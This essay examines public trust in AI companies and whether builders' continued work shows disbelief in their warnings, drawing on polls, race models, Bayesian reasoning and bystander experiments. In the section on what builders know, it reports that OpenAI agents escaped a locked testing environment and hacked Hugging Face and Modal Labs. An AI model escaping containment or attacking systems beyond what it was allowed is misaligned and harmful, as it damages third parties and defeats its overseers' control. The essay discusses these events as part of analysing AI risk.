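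The survey treated AI scientists as one group, so it can't show whether people trust a university professor such as Bengio more than a researcher employed by OpenAI.

### Chatbots, companies and chief executives

People make a similar distinction about the technology itself. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that in all 47 countries surveyed, people trusted the technical ability of AI systems more than their safety or their effect on society.

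Americans' reported trust in AI depends on what pollsters ask them to trust it to do. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 51% said they used AI for research, but only 21% trusted the information it gave them most or almost all of the time (The National, 2026). Two other surveys asked about the public interest rather than accuracy. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 46% had confidence in AI to act in the public interest in a university survey in the summer of 2026. When Eom and colleagues asked whether generative AI was designed to operate in the public's best interest, 28.9% agreed. Their respondents could choose "neither agree nor disagree", and 29.5% did, which probably explains much of the difference.

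Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the latest report in a series run with Bentley University, found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. That share had risen slowly for two years to reach 31% in 2025, and even after the fall it was higher than in 2023 and 2024. Between 2025 and 2026, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%, while 9% thought it did more good.

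Most of the decline in trust was among young adults. Trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 30% to 20% among adults under 30, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Unfamiliarity with AI is an unlikely cause, since Gallup found that familiarity had increased in every age group.

The Bentley-Gallup question is about adoption, so a respondent may have been thinking of a bank that uses AI to screen loans. Pew Research Center's question also covers development. In its *Americans and AI 2026*, a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Neither question is specifically about the few frontier companies whose leaders have issued warnings.

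Lahiri's *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* reports on a poll in which CNBC and the research company Generation Lab asked 1,088 people whether they trusted nine prominent figures in the AI industry to act responsibly. Each was distrusted by a majority. Distrust was lowest for Satya Nadella of Microsoft, at 65%, and highest for Alex Karp of the data company Palantir, at 81%.

Lahiri compared these results with surveys of the general public, but TechSpot noted that everyone in the CNBC sample was between 18 and 34. Gallup's figures suggest that this age group is more critical than older adults. Still, Quinnipiac's 74% came from adults of all ages, so distrust of AI executives is not confined to the young.

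Amodei's warnings had not made him better liked. About 75% of these young adults distrusted Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compared with about 70% for Musk and for Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Gizmodo. Reports differ on Altman. Gizmodo put distrust of him at about 75%, while TechSpot ranked him second only to Nadella for trust. Small differences between executives shouldn't count for much. Nadella's 65% distrust and 35% trust add up to 100%, so no answers were counted as "don't know", and some respondents must have been judging executives they had barely heard of.

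Anthropic has a much better reputation than its chief executive. Axios (2026) reported in May that the company came 15th in the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of America's most visible brands, while OpenAI came 68th. The ranking covers more than AI safety and surveys more than just young people, so it doesn't contradict the CNBC poll. But it shows how much poll results depend on whether the pollster names a company or the person who runs it.

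In remarks quoted by Common Dreams (2026), Amodei attributed the industry's poor standing to Americans' suspicion that technology companies are "cooking up some new way to screw them over". Such doubt about whether companies share the public's interests fits the Annenberg study, in which people questioned AI scientists' values far more than their ability.

### Governments and universities

Americans trust the government on AI even less than they trust AI companies. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, 8 points more than said the same about companies. Other surveys have found more or less trust depending on the wording. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports two from the spring of 2025. When the polling company Ipsos asked Americans whether they trusted their government to regulate AI *responsibly*, 31% agreed,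 the lowest share among the 30 countries surveyed. When Pew asked whether they trusted it to regulate AI *effectively*, 44% did and 47% did not.

Scientists and universities are more persuasive than federal agencies and businesses, at least on information in general. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) asked 1,036 adults what would help persuade them that something was true. Verification by scientists was extremely or very likely to persuade 49% of them, compared with 39% for an academic institution, 19% for federal agencies and 13% for a business. If the same proportions held for AI, a warning from a university would persuade about three times as many people as one from a company. They may not hold, because the Annenberg results show that scientists lose some of their usual credibility when the subject is AI.

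Only 36% of young Americans in the CNBC poll thought an independent expert body should set the rules for AI.

### Why trust is higher in parts of Asia

Americans have unusually little trust in their government to regulate AI responsibly. Across the 30 countries in the Ipsos survey, an average of 54% trusted their own government to do so. Trust varied widely within Asia. It was 81% in Singapore, 76% in Indonesia, 73% in Malaysia, 70% in Thailand and 65% in India, but 46% in South Korea and 32% in Japan, which was almost level with the United States.

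People trust companies slightly less than governments in the same survey. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that an average of 48% trust that companies using AI will protect their data. The 6-point difference is only a rough guide, because protecting data is a narrower task than regulating a technology.

The figures in Southeast Asia are most likely high because people there expect to gain from AI. Ipsos found that the countries most excited about AI tended to be those where most people thought it would help the economy, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia. Stanford HAI found that people in China, Indonesia, Thailand and Singapore were more hopeful than others about AI's effect on jobs. In the United States, by contrast, 67% expected AI to eliminate jobs and disrupt industries.

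Gillespie and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a wider set of countries, finding that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced ones. People in emerging economies were more likely to have had training in AI and to say they had already benefited from it, and they were more confident that industry would develop it in the public interest. The researchers suggest that AI offers these countries larger relative gains. That can't fully explain the difference, because people in Singapore, which is rich, trust AI more than people in most other advanced economies do.

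People's trust in a government to regulate AI probably also depends largely on how they feel about that government in general. In Pew Research Center's survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Pew's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* notes that these answers are linked to how favourably people see each power overall, and few respondents can have compared the three sets of rules. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, found that individuals who trust their government tend to be more positive about AI, but that countries with many such people are not necessarily more positive overall. General trust therefore helps to explain differences between people in the same country better than differences between countries.

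Sampling may also explain some of the gap. Stanford HAI cautions that online surveys in emerging economies, such as the one by Gillespie and colleagues, reach people who are younger, more urban and better educated than the general population. The differences between countries remained after the researchers controlled for age and education.

People can have high trust in their government and still be nervous about AI. In India, nervousness about AI rose 14 points in a year, the sharpest rise of any country in the Ipsos survey.

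### Democrats and Republicans change places

American opinion has become more partisan since the Annenberg study and, unusually, the parties have switched positions. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told the Rutgers researchers that they had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figures were 44% for Democrats and 56% for Republicans. Overall confidence barely moved, so the national average doesn't show the change.

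Rutgers surveyed 5,154 adults online between 5 July and 1 August, before Trump called the danger a hoax. The researchers filled quotas from volunteers instead of sampling at random, then weighted the results to match the population. That makes the exact percentages less certain, but Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found a similar reversal using a panel designed to represent all American adults. The share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in 2026, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. In 2024, about 60% of each party lacked confidence in AI companies. By 2026, the figures were 65% for Democrats and 53% for Republicans.

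The obvious explanation is the change of president in January 2025. Voters tend to trust institutions more when their own party is in power, and AI companies had become closely tied to the new administration's plans. Axios reported that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic, which had angered the administration by refusing to lift limits on military and surveillance uses of its models, had a gap of 1 point. But Gallup found that Republicans' trust in businesses in general to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% between 2025 and 2026, although they were still the most trusting group.

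Democrats and Republicans differed less over AI's likely effects than over whom to trust with it. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI's effect on the country to be negative.

Using AI also does not necessarily mean trusting it. Rutgers found that 48% of people who used AI every day were worried about it, compared with 50% of all Americans. The daily users were not much better informed, either. Although 82% of them said they understood the basics of how AI works, they correctly judged only 49% of a set of statements about it, compared with 48% for everyone. Someone can use a chatbot every day because it is convenient, or because an employer requires it, without having a favourable view of the company that made it.

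### What distrust does to belief in the danger

Distrust of AI companies can lead people to discount the companies' warnings about AI, but it can also make them more afraid of the technology. A voter who thinks AI executives will say anything for money may take their warnings of catastrophe for another sales pitch, and believe them less than the same warnings from a professor. But the voter may also reason that greedy people will neglect safety, and become more afraid of what they are building. Distrust should also weaken the executives' reassurances, including Amodei's claim that safe development is possible.

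Comparisons between groups better fit the idea that distrust makes people more worried about AI. Young adults have the least trust in businesses' use of AI, and Gallup found them especially likely to say that it does more harm than good (47%). Democrats have less confidence in AI companies than Republicans do and were also more worried in the September polls. If distrust mainly led people to dismiss the danger, the most distrustful groups would be the least worried.

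This evidence is weak, though. A gloomy view of the economy could make young people distrust business and dislike AI without either attitude causing the other. They may also be worried about lost jobs or cheating at school rather than extinction. And group averages can't show whether the same people both distrust the companies and fear the technology.

Pollsters could settle that last point cheaply by asking the same people both questions and publishing how the answers correlate. They would learn more by asking separately about executives' competence, honesty and concern for the public, as Walter and colleagues did for scientists. Repeated surveys of the same people could then show which attitude changes first. The Annenberg Public Policy Center already has a suitable panel, having interviewed 1,241 people in both early spring and summer 2026. If trust in AI companies fell after an event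 such as the Hugging Face attack, researchers could check whether the people who lost the most trust later became more afraid or less.

An experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers could record how worried people were about AI and how far they trusted its makers, then show everyone the same warning, attributed at random to a company head or a university scientist. If distrustful people found the warning less convincing when it came from the company head, distrust would be weakening it. To test whether distrust also increases fear of AI, the researchers could show some participants a true account of misconduct at an AI company, with no warning attached, and see whether they became more afraid. Both effects could occur in the same person, who might already fear the companies so much that nothing their leaders said would make much difference.

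## The argument that no one would build something they thought so dangerous

People who think that AI's makers would stop if they believed their own warnings are relying on an argument with four steps:

1. The people who build AI know its dangers better than anyone else.
2. People who believed in such a danger would stop building.
3. The builders have not stopped.
4. So they do not believe in the danger, and it is probably not real.

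Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes the natural reaction behind this argument in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). An outsider learns that people at frontier companies think AI may be able to destroy the world within three years, sees them going ahead at full speed, and wonders whether they are a "death cult". But this outsider takes the builders' belief at face value and concludes that they are reckless. Someone who thinks a sincere believer would stop can conclude from the same conduct that AI is not so dangerous.

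People also easily confuse what someone would do with what they should do. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, tells anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone to "maybe stop doing that". Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* makes the same demand in its title. These moral claims may well be right, but people often carry on with things they ought to stop, so continuing to build AI is poor evidence that someone doesn't believe it is dangerous.

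### What builders know, and who has stopped

Builders know things that outsiders don't because they see new models first, but most of that knowledge is about what the models can do now. The chance of a catastrophe also depends on how later models behave and on what rival companies and governments do, which nobody has observed yet. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gave the company's founding view of AI's impact as "we aren't confident it will go well". Builders can misjudge even their current systems. OpenAI agents escaped a locked testing environment before attacking Hugging Face, and they also hacked into a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

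The argument depends on AI developers knowing best how dangerous their work is, which is also a reason to take their warnings seriously. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believes no lab has solved alignment (getting AI to do what its makers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Dismissing such warnings would be reasonable if there were independent grounds for thinking the developers were lying, but their insincerity is what the argument is meant to prove.

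Some of the people building AI have stopped. Franzen (2026) recounts in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Alexander (2026) gives earlier cases in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit that works on alignment. Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity.

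Others share the fear but stay in their jobs. Shortly after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

Departures also skew outsiders' view of the people who build AI. When the most worried people leave, those who remain are on average less worried, or better able to live with the worry. Someone who looks only at the people still building will miss those who quit because they thought the work was too dangerous, as the argument predicts they would.

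No frontier company has stopped building altogether, however. Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, but the company has since resumed. Whether this shows disbelief in the danger depends on what a company that sincerely believed in it would do when it had rivals.

### Why two sincere companies might race

Two hypothetical companies each sincerely believe that a race between them carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. If both pause, each earns 5 from the products it already sells. If only one races, it gains 20, the other gains nothing, and the chance of catastrophe is 8%. If both race, each gains 10 and the chance rises to 10%. A catastrophe costs each company 100, whether or not it raced.

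A company's average payoff is its gain minus its expected loss, which is the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the probability of one. If only one company races, it can expect 20 − 8 = 12, while its rival can expect 0 − 8 = −8. The last column repeats the calculation for a catastrophe in which each company loses 300.

| What the companies do | Gains | Chance of catastrophe | Expected payoffs at a cost of 100 | Expected payoffs at a cost of 300 |
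|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 5 and 5 | 0% | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| One races | 20 and 0 | 8% | 12 and −8 | −4 and −24 |
| Both race | 10 and 10 | 10% | 0 and 0 | −20 and −20 |

At a cost of 100, a company does better by racing whatever its rival does. Racing brings 12 instead of 5 if the rival pauses, and 0 instead of −8 if the rival races. Both companies therefore race and end up with 0, even though neither doubts the danger and both would have preferred the 5 they would each have got if both had paused.

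A company caught in what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma would keep racing while asking somebody to make everyone slow down together. Something like this happened in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). According to Axios, they acknowledged that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

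A month earlier, in an interview covered by Quartz (2026), Anthropic's Jack Clark had compared the company's position to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake. Anthropic can in fact stop training its own models, but it cannot make other companies stop.

The example depends heavily on the size of the loss from a catastrophe. If the loss is 300, a company that races alone can expect −4, which is worse than the 5 it gets if both companies pause. Racing is the better choice only if the rival races too (−20, compared with −24 for pausing). A company that keeps going must therefore either doubt that the loss would be so large or expect its rival not to pause. This makes building somewhat stronger evidence of disbelief, and it would be stronger still if the companies could check on each other. If the loss is above 500, pausing is better even against a rival who races, because the two extra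 percentage points of risk outweigh the 10 gained by joining in.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found a similar pattern in a more realistic model. Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster can end both firms' profits, and the risk grows as the gap widens. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither firm would gain by changing its behaviour alone. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms may either race or pace themselves, and at high levels pacing is the only equilibrium. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new models for a while, because a firm can then build a lead before its rival responds.

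Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about profits. A cost of 100 may be about right for such a firm, but it looks far too low for an executive who thinks about human extinction, which would kill the executive's own family too. For someone who put the risk at 10% and gave those deaths their full weight, the cost would probably be above 500, and that person should stop if the rest of the example holds. But companies don't bear most of the harm they might do to others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats this as one of three separate parts of the incentive to race, along with impatience and the contest for the prize.

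The two extra percentage points of risk matter as much as the severity of the catastrophe. If the rival is going to race anyway, and joining in adds nothing to the danger, the company faces the same chance of catastrophe either way, so the severity cancels out of the comparison, however bad the catastrophe would be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches this result for a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as humans at all kinds of tasks, in which a disaster would harm both the winner and the loser.

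Now suppose a company believes that by joining it would *lower* the risk, from 8% to 6%, because it would take more care than its rival. The danger would then give it a reason to build, and the worse the potential catastrophe, the stronger that reason would be. Anthropic's founders held a version of this view. Amodei writes that they thought the existence of a company run on their principles could reduce the overall risk from AI.

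The companies may be wrong about the strategy. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out a prisoner's dilemma like the one above and then disputes it, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that advocates of racing may overestimate the gains. If that is right, the companies are acting against their own interests. But a company can misjudge how its rivals will respond and still believe in the danger.

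### A formal model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman analysed such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

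A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

If a team doesn't know how skilled anyone is, including itself, cutting its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut adds *ε* to the chance of disaster. The teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss balance, at a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is 1 or more.

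With two teams, maximum enmity and *µ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If two teams halve their enmity, they both choose complete safety and the risk disappears. These figures aren't forecasts, since nobody knows the real values. But every team in the model knows exactly how dangerous its project is and considers disaster the worst outcome, or tied for worst, and the teams still sacrifice safety to compete.

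The model is less useful for explaining why someone who believes AI is dangerous would enter the race at all, because it gives teams no option to stay out. Its treatment of enmity is more useful. A company that says a careless rival must not get there first is describing high enmity (*e*), which leads teams in the model to give up safety. The belief that brings cautious people into the race could therefore make them less cautious once they join.

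Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that more information increases the risk. In the two-team example, the risk rises from a half to two thirds if each team knows its own skill, or if each knows both teams' skills. This seems to conflict with Fudenberg and Koh, who found that secrecy makes pacing harder. But the teams in the 2013 model choose only once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and respond. Openness is more likely to help when a company can react to a rival that speeds up.

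### The reasons builders give

The companies' oldest reason is that someone less careful would build AI if they didn't. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman emailed Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If so, Altman wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first" (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). Fortune (2026) reports that Musk testified in April that OpenAI exists because Google co-founder Larry Page did not seem to take the risks seriously and called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life.

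Former OpenAI employees later founded Anthropic, which gives the same reason. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its AI model, denies any contradiction in building a technology the company thinks may be among the most dangerous in history. It calls the decision "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have developers focused on safety at the frontier than leave the frontier to others.

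The history of these companies is the best objection to their reasoning. Altman wanted an alternative to Google, and Anthropic's founders then wanted an alternative to OpenAI. Google is still building AI, so three companies are now competing where there might have been one. Each company that joins because it believes AI is coming anyway helps to bring it about. Any company can also believe that it is the careful one. Buterin objects that such plans amount to a company saying "we are the good guys" and concluding that it should accelerate, when its rivals may be just as convinced of their own cause.

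A company also doesn't have to choose between racing and giving up. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a frontier company stop work on new capabilities, move the staff to alignment and existing products, and resume training if nobody else pauses. In the two-company example, this would be worth trying at a cost of 300, because the rival would also prefer a joint pause, but at a cost of 100 the rival would take advantage of the pause. Irving concedes that companies would have to judge whether their pause was working from ambiguous evidence, which they don't usually act on.

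Another reason is that safety research needs frontier models. Amodei objected to the 2023 pause for this reason, and he calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how AI goes wrong. Researchers could hardly have studied how agents conspire before there were agents capable of it. But if current models are such a rich source, researchers could spend years studying them without anyone training stronger ones, so the argument justifies access to frontier models much more than it justifies developing more advanced ones.

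Some supporters of the companies answer that a careful company should get ahead and then use its lead to work on safety. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, infers from Anthropic's conduct that it plans to do this by racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pausing to do alignment research. CA23 thinks the plan is deeply flawed, partly because Anthropic looks likely to have less than a month's lead. Still, a critic who looked closely at the company's behaviour concluded that it was gambling on controlling a dangerous technology, not that it thought the technology was safe.

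Builders also argue that the benefits justify the risk. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. On this view, delay also harms people. However, most of the people exposed to the risk never agreed to take it, and extinction is permanent, unlike a ten-year delay in finding a cure. *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes to Amodei an estimate of a 10–25% chance of civilisational catastrophe. It argues that anyone who believes this should be urgently looking for an alternative to both charging ahead and never proceeding.

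Amodei argues that developers decide how large the risks of AI are, rather than facing a fixed probability of disaster, and that the right choices can make those risks very small. A listener may take "AI could kill everyone" to mean that the speaker expects it, when the speaker means that it could happen if people are careless. Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2026), notes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that when a television interviewer asked Amodei whether AI could kill all humans, the closest he came to an answer was that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". The sceptics are partly right, because builders who expect their precautions to work are less afraid than their starkest warnings suggest.

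All of these reasons support building AI, which makes the builders rich, and people more readily accept arguments whose conclusions benefit them. So8res asks whether being paid billions changes the morality of building AI more safely than a competitor would. Ivan Vendrov, a former Anthropic employee, describes a "fear-greed complex" at the company in *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026), and the two motives can coexist. Self-serving belief is a good reason to distrust the companies' case for building AI, but people who have talked themselves into something do believe it. They may genuinely fear AI and still have poor grounds for believing they are the right people to build it.

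### The Manhattan Project as a test case

Both builders and critics of AI compare it to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In the 2015 email, Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". In 2026, the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao used the comparison to warn that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. The Manhattan Project is a useful test of the argument because we know what its builders believed and whether the danger was real.

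The Manhattan Project physicists knew they were trying to make a weapon of unprecedented power. Many of them, including refugees from Europe, joined because they feared that Nazi Germany would get one first. The bombs they built killed well over a hundred thousand people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. An observer in 1944 would have been wrong to argue that nobody would build something so terrible if they thought it would work, and wrong to conclude that the bomb would fail.

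The scientists' later conduct gives less support to the argument that a rival makes building necessary. By late 1944 there was good evidence that Germany had no serious bomb programme, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project for that reason, but hardly anyone else did. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the remaining scientists tested the first bomb in July. Some had new reasons by then, such as ending the war with Japan, but the reason many of them had joined was gone. Today's AI builders might also continue after their stated reasons no longer apply.

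However, the physicists expected the bomb to kill an enemy, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill the people who caused it. The closer parallel is Edward Teller's suggestion in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and destroy all life. Before testing a bomb, the project's physicists calculated that this was practically impossible, so they did not believe they were taking a one in ten chance of killing everyone. The Manhattan Project therefore shows that people sometimes build what they think is terribly dangerous, but it is weaker evidence that they would knowingly run a large risk of destroying themselves.

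### How much building reveals

Building AI is evidence that someone doesn't believe it is dangerous only to the extent that disbelievers build it more often than believers do. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If both groups nearly always build AI, an observer can learn almost nothing about which group someone belongs to from the fact that they build it.

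Suppose 100 people are in a position to run an AI company and all of them warn of catastrophe, but only 50 are sincere. If 90% of the sincere people build AI anyway, because of the competitive pressures and other reasons described above, and all of the insincere people do, then 45 of the 95 builders are sincere, or about 47%. An observer who started out thinking each person was 50% likely to be sincere should therefore lower that estimate by less than three percentage points after seeing the person build.

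The result depends on the assumed figure of 0.9. If only half of sincere believers would build, the probability of sincerity falls to 33%, and if one in ten would, it falls to 9%. People who find the original argument obvious are in effect assuming a very low number. The true figure could be well below 0.9, given that some employees have resigned. However, the assumption that every disbeliever builds favours the sceptics, since someone who thinks AI is overhyped may prefer to start a different sort of company. If only half of disbelievers built, and 90% of believers still did, building would *raise* the probability of sincerity to 64%.

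The inference weakens further when it moves from what builders believe to whether the danger is real. Suppose an observer thinks the danger is as likely as not to be real, and that builders are right about it 60% of the time. Learning that a builder disbelieved in the danger would lower the observer's estimate from 50% to 40%. But the observer has only seen the builder building, which lowered the probability that the builder's warnings are sincere from 50% to 47%, so the probability that the danger is real falls from 50% to about 49.5%. It would fall further if builders were better judges. But builders have a financial motive to think their product is safe, so their disbelief would be weaker evidence than that of an expert with nothing at stake.

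The evidence of insincerity would be much stronger if companies did something that people who sincerely believed in the danger would rarely do. A company might keep building AI after inspectors had confirmed that its rivals had stopped, when it could no longer argue that someone else would get there first. It might also reject a limit on the pace of development that bound every competitor equally, or refuse precautions that cost it almost nothing. If one in ten sincere believers and nine in ten disbelievers would act this way, a single such act would lower the probability that a company was sincere from 50% to 10%.

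Private records could also help, because people have less reason to perform when they don't expect an audience. If emails showed executives laughing among themselves at the danger, they would be far better evidence of disbelief than the building of data centres. The emails released so far suggest the opposite. Altman's message about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI became public through Musk's lawsuit, as *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* explains. OpenAI published another, from November 2015, in which Altman planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Altman wrote both to Musk, who was already afraid of AI and whose support he wanted, so they are imperfect evidence of his private views.

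## Whether widespread use and investment are evidence of safety

Hospitals, banks and schools use AI, and investors put money into it, apparently without fearing catastrophe. Their behaviour, like that of the companies building AI, seems to contradict the warnings. Most of them have taken no side in the argument about extinction, so their behaviour can look like more neutral evidence of safety than the companies' behaviour does.

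Other people's behaviour is often useful evidence. A visitor to a town does well to eat where the locals eat, because they know the restaurants better. Similarly, someone who hears that AI may end the world, and then sees a doctor dictate notes to it, may assume the doctor would know if there were anything to worry about.

Shoppers also tend to assume that somebody has checked the products on sale, and to overestimate how strict the checks were. In 2011 the physicians Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin reported that 39% of adults in a national US survey wrongly believed that the Food and Drug Administration approves only "extremely effective" medicines, and a quarter wrongly believed that it approves only those without serious side effects. Medicines do at least need approval, but American law lets manufacturers sell most dietary supplements, which pharmacies sell alongside medicines, without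 it. Chatbots are closer to supplements, since no American agency has to approve a chatbot before its release.

Americans don't seem to give AI the same benefit of the doubt. Majorities in both parties told the Annenberg researchers in early 2026 that the government had done too little to regulate AI, which they would be unlikely to say if they thought officials had already vetted it. In a February poll by YouGov (2026), 63% had used AI, but 58% trusted it little or not at all. 54% thought companies were investing too much in AI, 22% the right amount and 4% too little. Neither using AI nor seeing companies invest in it had been enough to make most respondents trust it, though the poll can't rule out that they would have been even more worried if nobody around them used it.

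### The smoke-filled room

Other people's calm is poor evidence of safety when they are calm only because everyone else is. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) let smoke into a room through a vent while students filled in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students sat together, somebody reported it in only three of eight groups, and the rest kept writing even when the smoke made them cough. When one student sat with two actors told to seem unconcerned, only 10% of students reported it.

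If each group member had been as likely to make a report as a student who was alone, about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³) would have produced at least one report. Only 38% did. Eight groups is a small sample, but the difference is very large.

There are two common explanations. People may see the danger and hide their fear to avoid looking foolish, or the calm of others may persuade them that there is no danger. Katja Grace (2021), who studies the future of AI, notes that Latané and Darley leaned towards the second explanation. Students who stayed in the room reportedly decided that the smoke did not come from a fire. The first explanation seems to fit AI better, at least in the United States, because most Americans tell pollsters in private that they are worried. If other people's calm has affected them, it has probably stopped them from acting on the worry or talking about it.

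Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, applied the experiment to those dangers in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. People still leave the building when it rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by going. Yudkowsky expected no such signal before AGI, because people can explain away each advance. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, they could conclude that chess had been easier than it looked. He therefore argued that people who wait until everyone agrees that it is time to act will wait too long.

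Yudkowsky also doubted that experts had much basis for their calm. At one conference, most members of a panel of famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

Grace objects that people do not escape danger this way, even in fires. People often ignore fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, those who sat with actors stayed where they were even though an alarm was ringing. Ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths store in 1979, all in the restaurant, where some customers had apparently hoped to finish their meals. According to Grace, societies usually come to recognise a danger gradually, as evidence builds up, discussion spreads and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking first. Fear of looking foolish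 slows this process but does not stop it. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested more simply that alarms work, when they do, because schools drill children to obey them.

Opinion since then fits Grace's account better. The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points in about eight months of 2023, though no single event had settled the argument. The smoke-filled room experiment is also a poor match for the present situation because nobody in the room spoke up. Several of the best-informed people in AI have publicly warned of danger, and some of them then went back to working on it. Latané and Darley did not test how students respond when an actor warns of a fire but continues filling in the questionnaire.

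### How a hundred adoptions can carry the evidence of two

Firms can copy each other for sensible reasons and still all be wrong. In an information cascade, people copy the choices they see others make, whatever their own information suggests. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed how this happens when people decide in turn whether to adopt something.

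Suppose the people in the queue are firms deciding whether to buy an AI tool that is as likely to be worth its price as not. Each firm runs a private trial that gives the right answer 70% of the time, and can see what earlier firms decided but not how their trials went. It buys if it thinks the tool is probably worth the price, and tosses a coin if the chances are even.

The first firm buys if its trial goes well and declines if it goes badly. If the first firm bought and the second firm's trial also goes well, the second buys too. If the second firm's trial goes badly, the two results cancel out and the firm tosses a coin. A third firm that sees two purchases knows that the first trial went well and that the second probably did. That is enough to outweigh a bad trial of its own, so it buys regardless of its own result. The fourth firm can work this out, so it learns nothing from the third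 firm's purchase and buys regardless too.

| Firm | Result of its own trial | Earlier purchases it can see | Its estimate that the tool is worthwhile | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | 0 | 70% | Buys |
| 2 | Good | 1 | 84% | Buys |
| 3 | Bad | 2 | 57% | Buys |
| 4 | Bad | 3 | 57% | Buys |
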